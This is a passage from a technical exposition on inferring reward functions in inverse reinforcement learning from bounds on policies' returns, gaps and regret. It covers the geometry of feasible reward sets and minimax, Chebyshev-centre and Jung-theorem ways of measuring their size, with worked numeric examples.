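# Inferring a reward from bounds on how well several policies perform

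## The problem and the concepts it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number assigned to each action in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches behaviour and tries to infer the reward behind it. Here, the observer also knows bounds on how well several agents perform. For example, one agent scores at least 0.6, and another falls short of the best possible score by at most 0.1. The observer wants to know which rewards are consistent with both the behaviour and the bounds.

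*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) takes its example from motor racing. A racing company can watch professionals, test drivers and young talents from its development programme, and it wants to recover the reward that the professionals pursue, that is, how much a second gained is worth against worn tyres or the risk of a crash. Asking them for a formula is unlikely to work. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) makes the same point about ordinary driving, where it may be difficult to write down exactly how the different things a driver wants trade off against each other. But the company has a fair idea of how good each driver is. If it knows that a junior loses very little by braking early at every corner, then the true reward, whatever it is, cannot penalise early braking much.

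### States, policies and occupancy measures

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For now, the observer knows all of these except the reward. A policy, such as a driver's habits, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

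What matters about a policy, for the purpose of scoring it, is how often it leads to each state-action pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the usual definition of the occupancy measure, the normalised discounted frequency of each pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(pair at step 0) + γ Pr(pair at step 1) + γ² Pr(pair at step 2) + …]

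The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. Equivalently, if the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, d(s, a) is the probability that (s, a) is the last pair before it stops.

In a toy example with γ = 0.9, a car starts on a track, where the driver brakes either early or late. Braking early keeps the car on the track, while braking late puts it in the gravel at the next step, where it stays.

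| Policy | Track, early | Track, late | Gravel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always early | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always late | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Even odds at each step | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The occupancy measures in this table depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. An observer who knows the policy and the dynamics can therefore compute them before knowing anything about what the driver wants.

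### Return and regret

The return of a policy is its expected discounted total reward, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale as the rewards. It equals the inner product of the occupancy measure d with the reward, which is the sum of each entry of d times the reward of that pair. The driver who brakes at even odds has a return of 0.09 r(track, early) + 0.09 r(track, late) + 0.82 r(gravel).

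This expression is linear in the reward, because a fixed policy has an occupancy measure that is a fixed list of weights, and the expression is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. It is not linear in the driver's action probabilities. Averaging the first two rows of the table gives 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, which is far from the third row, because a driver who brakes late only half the time still soon ends up in the gravel.

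Even an exact measurement of one policy's return can leave open which action is better. Suppose there is one state and two actions, A and B, with unknown rewards a and b between 0 and 1. A policy that picks A with probability 0.7 has return 0.7a + 0.3b. If that return is exactly 0.6, the possible pairs (a, b) form a straight segment across the unit square, from roughly (0.86, 0), where A is far better, to (0.43, 1), where B is far better. If the measurement shows only that the return is at least 0.6, every pair in the square that gives a higher return is also possible.

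Regret, or suboptimality, is the best achievable return under a reward minus the policy's return. For the same driver, it is 0.3(a − b) when A is the better action and 0.7(b − a) when B is. Regret therefore has a kink where the best action changes, so it is not linear in the reward. An upper bound on regret is still equivalent to a set of linear conditions, one for each rival policy. For example, the driver's regret is at most 0.1 exactly when 0.3(a − b) ≤ 0.1 and 0.7(b − a) ≤ 0.1.

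A performance bound is an upper or lower limit on a policy's return, on its regret, or on the gap between two policies' returns. The reward functions that satisfy every bound make up the feasible set. Since multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every return by ten, the set needs a normalisation, a restriction on the scale of rewards. Poiani and colleagues keep each reward between 0 and 1, while Kim and colleagues use non-negative rewards that sum to one over all state-action pairs.

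### Why behaviour alone leaves the reward open

Classical inverse reinforcement learning observes one expert, assumes that the expert's policy is optimal, and uses no performance figures. In the two-action case, watching an expert who always picks A establishes only that a ≥ b, which leaves half of the unit square of possible rewards.

Ng and Russell (2000) described the general situation in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) write out their condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. Let R be the list of state rewards, P the transition matrix under the expert's policy, and Pₐ the transition matrix if the agent took action a everywhere. The expert's policy is optimal when, for every action a,

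(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted total reward the expert collects from that state on. Multiplying it by P gives the expected value of the next state when the expert chooses the action, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the expected value when the action is a. The condition requires that no single departure from the expert's policy increase the expected value of the next state.

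If the reward is constant, every state has the same value. Every row of P and of Pₐ adds up to one, so the difference is zero and the condition holds whatever the expert did. Every policy is optimal under such a reward. The slides use R = 0 as the example. Requiring rewards to add up to one excludes the zero reward, but, as Kim and colleagues note, the reward that gives each pair an equal share still passes every test of optimality.

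Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed picking the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) lists maximum margin, maximum entropy and minimum Hessian eigenvalue among the selection criteria that followed. The selected reward depends on the criterion as well as on the expert.

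The choice of reward matters when somebody uses it for something new. An optimal driver picks A under both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), so no amount of watching the expert under the old rules can distinguish these rewards. Suppose the rules then change and lower A's reward by 0.2. The driver should still pick A under the first reward, where it is worth 0.7 against 0.1, but should switch under the second, where A is worth 0.3 against 0.4.

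### From one reward to all compatible rewards

An observer can also decline to pick. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, took the whole class of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour as their object of study. The set itself goes back to Ng and Russell, whom they credit with it. What they added was an explicit formula for its members, together with an analysis of how errors in the estimated expert and environment carry over to the set. A reward makes the expert optimal exactly when it has the form

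r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V at the next state) − ζ(s, a),

where V is any function of the state, and ζ is zero for actions the expert plays and zero or positive for the rest. The terms in V are a case of potential shaping, a change to the reward, built from a function of the state, that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The term ζ(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once and then going back to the expert's policy.

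In the formula, only the normalisation limits how large ζ may be; the expert's behaviour does not. Metelli and colleagues explain the intuition that seeing an expert play an action is evidence that the action is optimal, but not evidence of how bad the other actions are.

Performance bounds supply some of the missing information. Suppose that, besides the expert who always picks A, there is a second driver who always picks B, and the company knows that this driver loses at most 0.2. Then a − b lies between 0 and 0.2, and the feasible set shrinks from 50 to 18 per cent of the unit square. This rules out the reward (0.9, 0.1). It also settles what to recommend under the new rules. They lower the reward for A by 0.2, so B is at least as good as A under every remaining reward, and the company can recommend B without knowing a or b. Poiani and colleagues proved the general result that each additional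 driver puts linear limits on ζ, but only for actions that this driver plays and the optimal expert does not.

The feasible set contains infinitely many rewards, so no practical algorithm can output them all. Kim and colleagues describe their feasible set by a finite system of linear inequalities, much as three inequalities describe a triangle. A standard solver can then search the set for the reward that maximises some quantity of interest. *Reward Compatibility* (2025), a later paper on the foundations of the field, concludes that the framework is only a theoretical tool because the rewards cannot all be listed. That conclusion seems too strong for problems with few states and actions. The objection is stronger for large state spaces, where Kim and colleagues themselves use penalties that enforce the inequalities only approximately.

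### Where performance bounds come from

One source of these bounds is measurement. A team may know a driver's season total but not what earned the points, or a firm may know the profit a pricing rule made but not how much each decision contributed. Such a total gives the policy's return exactly if it accurately records the reward, or a range if it is a noisy average over a few runs.

Another source is a declared level of skill, which is what the racing company has. Poiani and colleagues assume one optimal expert and a known ceiling on how far each of the other drivers falls below that expert. Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert and work only with imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated maximum regret. They have in mind robot operators of varying skill and the human raters whose judgements are used to train language models. They concede that these ceilings may be unknown in practice,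 in which case they tune them, starting loose and tightening gradually. A ceiling set this way is a modelling choice, so the feasible set that follows from it deserves less trust.

An observer may instead be able to judge only that one policy performs better than another, which requires no numerical estimate. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes such comparisons in a general scheme that covers any feedback restricting the true reward to some set. Several pieces of feedback restrict it to the intersection of their sets.

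These sources differ in whether they can exclude a constant reward. Such a reward gives every policy zero regret, so it satisfies any upper bound on regret, and adding more skilled demonstrators doesn't exclude it. It also satisfies a comparison that allows ties. Two measured returns that differ do exclude it, as does knowing that one driver beats another by at least some positive margin. An observer who has only upper bounds on regret should therefore expect the feasible set to include some rewards under which skill makes no difference.

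### What remains to be determined

The first question is which rewards are consistent with a given list of bounds. These rewards form the feasible set. Because return is linear in the reward, finding this set is largely a problem in the geometry of linear inequalities, and the answer depends on the kind of bound. The second question is how far apart the rewards in the set are, which can be measured by its diameter, the largest distance between any two of them.

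The other question is what an observer can decide despite the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli strictly separate what is known about the reward from how it will be used, and the two-action case supports this separation. After the second driver, a and b could each still be almost anything between 0 and 1, yet the choice under the new rules was settled, though in other cases it often will not be. A second paper by Lazzati and Metelli (2025), *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, starts from the fact that rewards which explain the same behaviour may call for different policies in a new setting. The observer then needs a rule for choosing among them and some idea of how badly that choice could turn out.

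## Kinds of performance bound and the reward sets they define

Every performance bound rules out some rewards, and the shape of the set that remains depends on the kind of bound. The return of a policy with occupancy measure d under the reward r is written d·r. Most of what an observer is likely to know about performance takes one of four forms.

| What the observer knows | Condition on the reward r | Shape of the set |
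| --- | --- | --- |
| The return is between l and u | l ≤ d·r ≤ u | Slab between two parallel planes |
| One policy beats another by at least g | d₁·r − d₂·r ≥ g | Half-space |
| The regret is at most U | d′·r − d·r ≤ U for every policy d′ | Intersection of half-spaces |
| The regret is at least L | d′·r − d·r ≥ L for some policy d′ | Union of half-spaces |

A half-space is everything on one side of a plane. A set is convex if every mixture of two of its members is also a member. Slabs, half-spaces and intersections of half-spaces are convex. Any intersection of these sets is convex too, so an observer can keep adding bounds of these kinds and the result stays convex. Unions of half-spaces usually aren't convex. The regret condition with "every" gives an intersection of half-spaces and the one with "some" gives a union, so a standard solver can search the first set but usually not the second.

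### Intervals on a return

An observer who knows a policy's return exactly can place the reward on a plane. If the return is only known to within an interval, the possible rewards fill the slab between two parallel planes. (With more than three state-action pairs these are hyperplanes, but nothing else changes.)

The occupancy measure d is perpendicular to both planes, and the distance between them is (u − l)/‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of d. If a policy always visits the same pair, ‖d‖ is 1, and an interval of width 0.1 leaves a slab 0.1 thick. If a policy spreads its visits evenly over 100 pairs, ‖d‖ is 0.1, and the same interval leaves a slab 1 thick. An interval of a given width therefore constrains the reward less when the policy spreads its visits over many pairs.

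Two such slabs can still say a good deal together. The three-option example has one state and three actions, with unknown rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ between 0 and 1. Policy A plays actions 1 and 2 with equal probability and has a return between 0.6 and 0.7. Policy B plays actions 2 and 3 with equal probability and has a return between 0.2 and 0.3. Since each return is the average of two rewards, doubling gives

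1.2 ≤ r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.4

0.4 ≤ r₂ + r₃ ≤ 0.6.

Because r₃ cannot be negative, r₂ is at most 0.6. Because r₁ cannot exceed 1, r₂ is at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. It follows that r₁ is at least 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 and that r₃ is at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The ranges are therefore

r₁ in [0.6, 1], r₂ in [0.2, 0.6], r₃ in [0, 0.4].

They cannot be any narrower, because the feasible rewards (0.6, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0.4) reach all six endpoints between them.

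Policy B never plays action 1, but its interval still raises the lower bound on r₁. From A's interval alone, r₁ could be as low as 0.2, with action 2 earning the rest of A's return. B's low return rules out such a high reward for action 2, so action 1 must account for more of what A earns. This derivation uses only A's lower limit and B's upper limit. The other two limits remove corners of the feasible set without changing any of the ranges.

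The feasible set is smaller than the box described by these ranges. For example, the reward (1, 0.6, 0.4) lies within all three ranges but would give A a return of 0.8, which violates the bound on A. In larger problems, an observer can find the range of each component of the reward with two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. A linear program optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, and solvers routinely handle large ones.

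### Gaps between two policies

A lower bound on the performance gap between two policies restricts the reward to one side of a plane. Kim and colleagues write this bound as (dᵢ − dⱼ)·r ≥ εᵢⱼ, meaning that policy i outperforms policy j by at least εᵢⱼ. They add such conditions to their regret bounds when the information is available. An upper bound on the gap would add a parallel plane and restrict the reward to the region between the two planes.

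Subtracting one policy's return from the other's cancels whatever the two policies have in common. In the three-option example, A and B both play action 2 half the time, so the gap between their returns is (r₁ − r₃)/2. Suppose the observer had no return intervals and knew only that A beats B by at least 0.3. Then r₁ − r₃ is at least 0.6, so r₁ must be at least 0.6 and r₃ at most 0.4, the same ranges as before. But r₂ could now be anything from 0 to 1, because the gap doesn't depend on it.

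A third party can make such a comparison. Lazzati and Metelli imagine showing someone videos of two drivers and asking who drives better. The answer constrains that person's reward, which may differ from what the drivers were pursuing. A preference alone corresponds to a margin of zero, so the plane passes through the origin.

They also list a version with more information in it, based on the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of choice. There the judge prefers the first policy with probability

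q = exp(J₁) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂)),

where J₁ and J₂ are the two returns. Solving for the gap gives J₁ − J₂ = ln(q/(1 − q)), so a known q places the reward on a plane. In the three-option example, a gap of 0.3 would correspond to a judge who prefers A to B about 57 per cent of the time. The translation is only as good as the model, though. A judge who is more decisive than the model assumes would make the gap look larger than it is.

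Gap bounds also add up along a chain. If one driver beats a second by at least 0.1, and the second beats a third by at least 0.2, then the first beats the third by at least 0.3 under every feasible reward. Kim and colleagues use this to guarantee a minimum gap between the best and worst policies under every feasible reward.

### Upper bounds on regret

An upper bound on regret compares the policy with every possible rival. Suppose the observer knows that A falls short of the best achievable return by at most 0.1. The best achievable return is the largest of the three rewards, so the bound amounts to three conditions, one for each action that might be best:

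r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.2, r₂ − r₁ ≤ 0.2, r₃ ≤ (r₁ + r₂)/2 + 0.1.

Each constraint defines a half-space of rewards, and the intersection of half-spaces is convex. Lazzati and Metelli give the same reason in terms of functions. The best achievable return is convex in the reward because it is the maximum of many linear functions of the reward. Subtracting the policy's own return, which is linear, leaves a convex function, and the rewards for which this function stays below a fixed bound form a convex set.

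Combining this regret bound with the return intervals narrows the ranges to [0.6, 0.8] for r₁, [0.5, 0.6] for r₂ and [0, 0.1] for r₃. For example, if r₁ + r₂ is at least 1.2 and r₁ exceeds r₂ by at most 0.2, then r₂ is at least 0.5.

A problem with many states has too many rival policies to write down one inequality for each. It is enough to consider deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, because one of them is always optimal. But a 20 by 20 grid with five actions, the size Kim and colleagues use in an experiment, still has 5⁴⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 280 digits.

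Kim and colleagues avoid the list. They define the feasible set as all non-negative rewards that add up to one and give each demonstrator k a regret of at most εₖ. They then replace the maximum over policies with an auxiliary value function v, which assigns a number v(s) to each state and must satisfy, for every state s and action a,

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v at the next state).

Any v that satisfies these inequalities gives a ceiling on the return of every policy at once. To see this, take any policy, multiply each inequality by d(s, a), and add them all up. The rewards add up to the policy's return, d·r. Most of the terms in v cancel, because each visit to a state either happens at the start or follows a visit to some other pair. What survives is the contribution of the starting states:

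(1 − γ) × (expected v at the start) ≥ d·r.

The ceiling can be loose, since raising v by the same amount in every state keeps all the inequalities true. But the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable discounted total from each state, also satisfies them, and its ceiling equals the best achievable return. Finding the best policy and finding the lowest ceiling are dual linear programs, so they have the same optimal value.

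A demonstrator's regret is therefore at most εₖ exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities above together with

(1 − γ) × (expected v at the start) − dₖ·r ≤ εₖ.

If such a v exists, the best achievable return is no higher than the ceiling it sets, so the regret is within the bound. Conversely, if the regret is within the bound, the optimal value function is such a v. That function depends only on the reward, so the same v works for every demonstrator, and each new demonstrator adds one inequality.

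In the three-option example, v is a single number. If we write m for (1 − γ)v, the conditions are that m is at least as large as r₁, r₂ and r₃, and that m − (r₁ + r₂)/2 is at most 0.1. Eliminating m gives the three inequalities listed earlier. For the grid, the linear program has 2,000 unknown rewards and 400 unknown values, with 2,000 inequalities that link them and one more for each demonstrator. The combinations of rewards and values that satisfy these inequalities form a flat-sided set. The feasible set is the projection of that set onto the rewards, so it is flat-sided too.

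The construction requires known transition probabilities and a table of states. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) works without either, using only records of past treatment to help clinicians design a reward for weaning patients off mechanical ventilation. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the patient's state, with unknown weights w. If μ lists the discounted total of each feature under a policy, the policy's return is w·μ, so the same geometry applies with μ in place of d.

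They start from an earlier notion, the consistent reward polytope, which contains every w such that w·μ ≤ w·μ_b + ε for all policies, where μ_b belongs to the observed clinicians. This is an upper bound on regret. They then replace it with a relative, two-sided condition,

w·μ_b / |1 + ε| ≤ w·μ ≤ w·μ_b / |1 − ε|,

on the grounds that a learned policy should be allowed to score somewhat above or somewhat below the observed treatment. They state this for every policy. Taken literally, that would require even the worst conceivable treatment to score nearly as well as the clinicians, which only an almost constant reward could achieve. The procedure they actually give checks only the policy that is optimal for w. An exactly optimal policy can't score below the clinicians, so when the clinicians' return is positive, the lower limit has no effect except through errors in planning or estimation.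 The upper limit, for ε below 1, requires the clinicians to achieve at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible return. So the condition is still mainly an upper bound on regret, but in relative terms.

A drawback of relative regret is that, unlike absolute regret, it changes when a constant is added to every reward. If the best return is 0.2 and the clinicians achieve 0.1, their relative regret is 50 per cent. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which treatment is better, but the returns become 1.2 and 1.1, and the relative regret falls to about 8 per cent.

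Prasad and colleagues handle the infinitely many policies with a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a proposed w and either accepts it or returns a half-space that excludes it and keeps all acceptable weights. The oracle finds the best policy for w and checks whether that policy violates the condition. If it does, the violated inequality defines the half-space. An optimiser that calls the oracle repeatedly generates only the inequalities it needs. Kim and colleagues' program is more convenient when the transition probabilities are known, because it has a fixed size and doesn't require running a planner during the optimisation.

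### Lower bounds on regret

An observer may also know that a policy is not very good, in the form of a lower bound on its regret. The bound holds if at least one rival beats the policy by the stated amount or more, so the feasible set of rewards is a union of half-spaces, one for each rival.

Suppose policy A from the three-option example falls at least 0.4 short of the best return, and the observer has no other information about A or B. Under the reward (1, 0, 0), action 1 earns 1 and A earns 0.5, so the bound holds. It also holds under (0, 1, 0), where action 2 earns 1 and A again earns 0.5. The average of these two rewards is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Under this reward, A's return of 0.5 is the best possible, so its regret is zero and the bound fails. The set of feasible rewards is therefore not convex.

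A value function does not show that the regret is large, because a suitable v only gives an upper bound on the best return, and there may be no policy that comes near that bound. Showing that the regret is at least L requires a rival d′ with d′·r − d·r ≥ L. When both d′ and r are unknown, this condition is not linear because it multiplies them together. An observer can instead fix the rival and solve one linear program for each deterministic policy, which takes three programs in the three-option example and 5⁴⁰⁰ on the grid.

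*Reward Compatibility* defines the feasible set as the rewards, with values between −1 and 1, for which the expert's regret lies in a known range [L, U]. Setting L and U to zero gives the classical case of an optimal expert, and setting only L to zero gives an ordinary upper bound. One of the paper's proofs includes a case where the feasible set consists of two separate pieces. The paper later replaces feasible sets with a graded measure.

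The problem lasts one step and has S equally likely states with two actions. The first action has the same unknown reward θ in every state, and the second has reward zero. The expert plays the first action in every state except one. If θ is positive, the expert is wrong only in that state, and its average regret is θ/S. If θ is negative, the expert is wrong in all the other states, and its average regret is |θ|(S − 1)/S. With four states and a regret between 0.1 and 0.2, θ must lie either between 0.4 and 0.8 or between about −0.27 and −0.13. The expert has made either one large mistake or three smaller ones, and the bound does not determine which. A value between the two intervals, such as θ = 0.2, would give a regret of 0.05, which is outside the range.

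With an upper bound alone, the possible rewards in the same problem form a single interval, from about −0.27 to 0.8. Adding the lower bound removes the middle of this interval. This is informative because the middle contains the rewards under which the choice of action hardly matters, but the remaining set is not convex.

Other knowledge sometimes removes the difficulty. If the observer knows which rival does better, they can replace the lower bound on regret with a gap bound, which defines a half-space. The return intervals in the three-option example have a similar effect. They require r₁ to be at least 0.6 and the other rewards to be at most 0.6, so action 1 is always optimal and A's regret is (r₁ − r₂)/2. A lower bound of 0.1 on this regret would then mean r₁ − r₂ ≥ 0.2, and the feasible set would remain convex.

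### Constant rewards and normalisation

Upper bounds on regret cannot exclude a constant reward, under which every policy has zero regret, and they also fail to exclude many other rewards. If any reward r is mixed with a constant reward, with weight t on r and 1 − t on the constant, the mixture ranks all policies as r does, but every regret is multiplied by t. For a small enough positive t, the mixture satisfies any list of upper bounds on regret, provided that none of the bounds is exactly zero.

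So as long as every demonstrator is allowed some regret, however little, any policy that is optimal under some reward is also optimal under some feasible reward. The bounds limit how much the choice of policy matters, and can make it matter very little, but they cannot determine which policy is best. If A's regret is at most 0.1, action 3 may still be the best of the three, but it cannot beat A by more than 0.1.

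Return intervals can exclude all constant rewards. A constant reward c gives every policy the return c, so c must lie in every interval. If two intervals do not overlap, as with A's [0.6, 0.7] and B's [0.2, 0.3], no constant fits both. A single interval cannot exclude all constants when the rewards range over [0, 1], because any constant inside the interval fits. A positive lower bound on a regret also excludes constant rewards, as does a positive margin between two policies.

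Without a normalisation, return intervals leave the reward unbounded in some directions. Adding 10 to r₁ and r₃ and subtracting 10 from r₂ changes neither A's return nor B's, so (10.8, −9.6, 10.1) gives the same two returns as the feasible reward (0.8, 0.4, 0.1). The two slabs intersect in an infinitely long column, and only the limits 0 and 1 cut it to a finite length. In general, each return interval bounds the reward in at most one direction, so bounding it fully from returns alone requires at least as many policies as state-action pairs.

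Regret bounds do not determine the level of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves every regret unchanged. They also mean little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. Under the reward (1, 0, 0), policy B has a regret of 1, the worst possible. Dividing that reward by 10 gives (0.1, 0, 0), which keeps the same preferences but reduces B's regret to 0.1. A regret of 0.1 is therefore the worst possible under the second reward but nearly optimal under the first.

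The choice of normalisation can also affect convexity. Restricting every reward to [0, 1] preserves it, as does requiring non-negative rewards that sum to one. Prasad and colleagues instead allow negative weights and require their absolute values to sum to one. This places the weights on the surface of a diamond, which is not convex because the midpoint between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is the zero vector, which is not on the surface. Their proof that the consistent set is convex applies only to the linear inequalities, before this restriction is added.

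A bound measured under one normalisation has to be rescaled for another. Kim and colleagues note that their regret levels assume rewards that add up to one and need rescaling otherwise, but the scaling factor depends on the unknown reward. In the three-option example, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ can be anything from 1.2 to 1.6, so a regret of 0.1 on the original scale becomes something between 0.063 and 0.083 when the rewards add up to one. To be sure of keeping the true reward, an observer has to use the larger figure.

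## Measuring the size of the feasible set

A new bound can shrink the feasible set a great deal by one measure and not at all by another. In the two-action example, the bound on the second driver, who always picks B, removed almost two thirds of the feasible area. But (0, 0) and (1, 1) both remained feasible, so the bound did not narrow the range of possible rewards for A.

The bound on the second driver helps a lot if the observer has to recommend an action after the rules lower A's reward by 0.2. With the expert alone, the observer could lose up to 0.2 in reward by recommending A and up to 0.8 by recommending B. With the bound added, recommending B loses nothing. The size of a feasible set therefore depends on what the observer intends to do with the reward.

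### Separating what is known from how it will be used

Lazzati and Metelli build this dependence into their definition of a reward-learning problem. A problem consists of the feedback, which determines the feasible set, and the application, which is what the observer wants to do. An application consists of a set of choices and a loss L(x, r), which measures how bad it is to choose x when the true reward is r. Their examples include the following.

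| Application | The observer chooses | Loss if the true reward is r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating a given policy | A policy | Absolute difference between the two policies' returns |
| Planning in a new environment | A policy | Regret of the chosen policy in that environment |
| Predicting the gap between two policies | A number | Absolute error of the prediction |
| Recovering the reward | A reward | Distance from r |

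An observer who knew r would simply minimise the loss. One who knows only the feasible set can work out the worst loss that each choice might incur, and pick the choice for which this worst loss is smallest. The minimax error is the loss that remains:

minimax error = min over choices x of [ max over feasible r of L(x, r) ].

Lazzati and Metelli call this the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application. It is zero if one choice is best under every feasible reward, which is true of recommending B under the new rules. Their algorithm Rob-ReL estimates uninformativeness for only one application, finding the gap between two policies.

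Most reward-learning algorithms instead find one reward that fits the feedback and then act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that there is no clear reason to prefer that reward to the other feasible ones, and that the user gets no estimate of how badly the choice could turn out.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter criterion, under which an application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same output. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where a yes-or-no test of this kind is too harsh. There is one state with three actions, and the only feasible rewards are (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0). The two rewards have different best actions, so the application fails the test however small Δ is, even though an observer who plays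 action 1 loses at most Δ.

They add that playing actions 1 and 2 with equal probability would be better still. This seems to be a mistake, since that mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture plays action 1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and loses Δ/(1 + Δ) under either reward. For Δ = 0.1, this loss is about 0.091, only slightly less than the loss of at most 0.1 from always playing action 1.

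Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because the feedback restricts the reward to a set but doesn't make some rewards in it more likely than others. An observer with a probability distribution over rewards could minimise the expected loss instead. The worst-case approach needs no such distribution, but a single far-fetched reward can determine the answer if the bounds don't exclude it.

### Diameter, centre and radius

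Suppose the observer must choose a reward, and the error is the distance between that reward and the true one. The Chebyshev centre of the feasible set is the reward that minimises the largest distance to any member of the set, and the Chebyshev radius is that minimised distance. Choosing the centre therefore minimises the worst-case error, and the radius is the minimax error. An observer who picks an arbitrary feasible reward can be wrong by as much as the set's diameter, which is the largest distance between two of its members, because the pick may be at one end of the set and the true reward at the other.

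In the three-option example, the ranges are [0.6, 1], [0.2, 0.6] and [0, 0.4]. If distance is the largest difference in any component, the diameter is 0.4, which is the distance between (0.6, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0.4). The centre is (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), the midpoint of each range. Choosing it as the estimate limits the error in any component to 0.2, half the error that the worst feasible choice could give.

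No choice can do better than halve it, provided that the distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. To see this, let r and r′ be two feasible rewards whose distance is the diameter D, and let c be any choice. By the triangle inequality,

D ≤ distance(r, c) + distance(c, r′).

The distances from any choice c to r and r′ add up to at least D, so at least one of them is at least D/2. The radius is therefore at least D/2. It is also at most D, because every feasible reward is within D of all the others. *Gromov-Hausdorff distance and Jung constant of finite-dimensional normed spaces* (2026) gives the corresponding limits, 1/2 and 1, for the Jung constant, which is the largest ratio of radius to diameter in a given space.

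How distance is measured determines where the ratio falls between these limits. If distance is the largest difference in any component, the ratio is always one half, because the observer can choose the midpoint of each component's range. With Euclidean distance, the ratio can be larger. For example, an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 has diameter 1, but its center is about 0.577 from each corner.

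Jung proved in 1901 how large the Euclidean ratio can get. In n dimensions,

D/2 ≤ radius ≤ √(n / (2(n + 1))) × D,

as *Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) states the theorem for sets of diameter 1. The factor on the right is 0.577 in two dimensions and 0.612 in three, and it approaches 0.707 as n grows. Lazzati and Metelli apply the theorem with one dimension for each component of the reward. However many components there are, the best choice reduces the worst Euclidean error by at least 29 per cent compared with an arbitrary feasible reward.

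*Geometrical bounds for the variance and recentered moments* (2020) derives Jung's theorem from the fact that the squared radius of a set equals the largest variance that any probability distribution on the set can have. Variance here means the average squared distance from the mean, which is half the average squared distance between two independent draws. If a distribution is concentrated on k points, two draws coincide with probability at least 1/k and are otherwise at most D apart, so the variance is at most ½(1 − 1/k)D². In n dimensions, n + 1 points are enough to reach the largest variance, and setting k = n + 1 gives Jung's factor. Equality requires n + 1 points that are all the same distance apart, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron.

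The three-option example is well short of this extreme. Its Euclidean diameter is 0.4√3, or about 0.69, because (0.6, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0.4) differ by the maximum of 0.4 in all three components. Under Jung's theorem, the radius could be as large as 0.42, but it is 0.35, half the diameter. The centre is again (0.8, 0.4, 0.2).

### Best choices that violate the bounds

The centre in the three-option example is a feasible reward, but it can also lie outside the feasible set in other cases. Lazzati and Metelli say that, as far as they know, nobody in reward learning had looked for a reward outside this set. They give two examples where the best choice is outside it, and performance bounds can produce both.

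One of them, rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, has a feasible set with corners (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). An observer who knew only that a policy playing three actions equally often has a return of at least 2/3 would get exactly this set. Each component can still be anything from 0 to 1. If the distance is the largest difference in any component, the centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the radius is 0.5. But the reward at the centre would give the policy a return of only 0.5, which is below the known bound of 2/3.

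Requiring the chosen reward to be feasible increases the worst-case error. The components of any feasible reward add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 2/3 or more, and the true value of that component might be 0. The best feasible choice is therefore (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), with a worst-case error of 2/3.

An observer who has to state what each action is worth with the smallest guaranteed error can reasonably accept an infeasible reward. There is less reason to accept one if someone will also use it to predict the return of the policy that the observer measured, because the prediction would contradict the measurement.

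If distance is Euclidean and the feasible set is convex, the centre must be feasible. Moving a choice from outside the set to the nearest feasible reward brings it closer to every feasible reward. Other distances do not generally have this property. *Gromov-Hausdorff distance and Jung constant of finite-dimensional normed spaces* cites a theorem about requiring the centre to be a mixture of members of the set. This requirement leaves the largest possible ratio of radius to diameter unchanged only if the distance comes from an inner product, as Euclidean distance does, or the space has at most two dimensions.

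Lazzati and Metelli's other example concerns planning. Suppose that always playing action 3 has a return of exactly 0.5, and so does an even mixture of actions 1 and 2. The feasible set is then the segment from (1, 0, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0.5). The observer must give a reward to a planner, which finds an optimal policy for it. The loss is the regret of that policy under the true reward.

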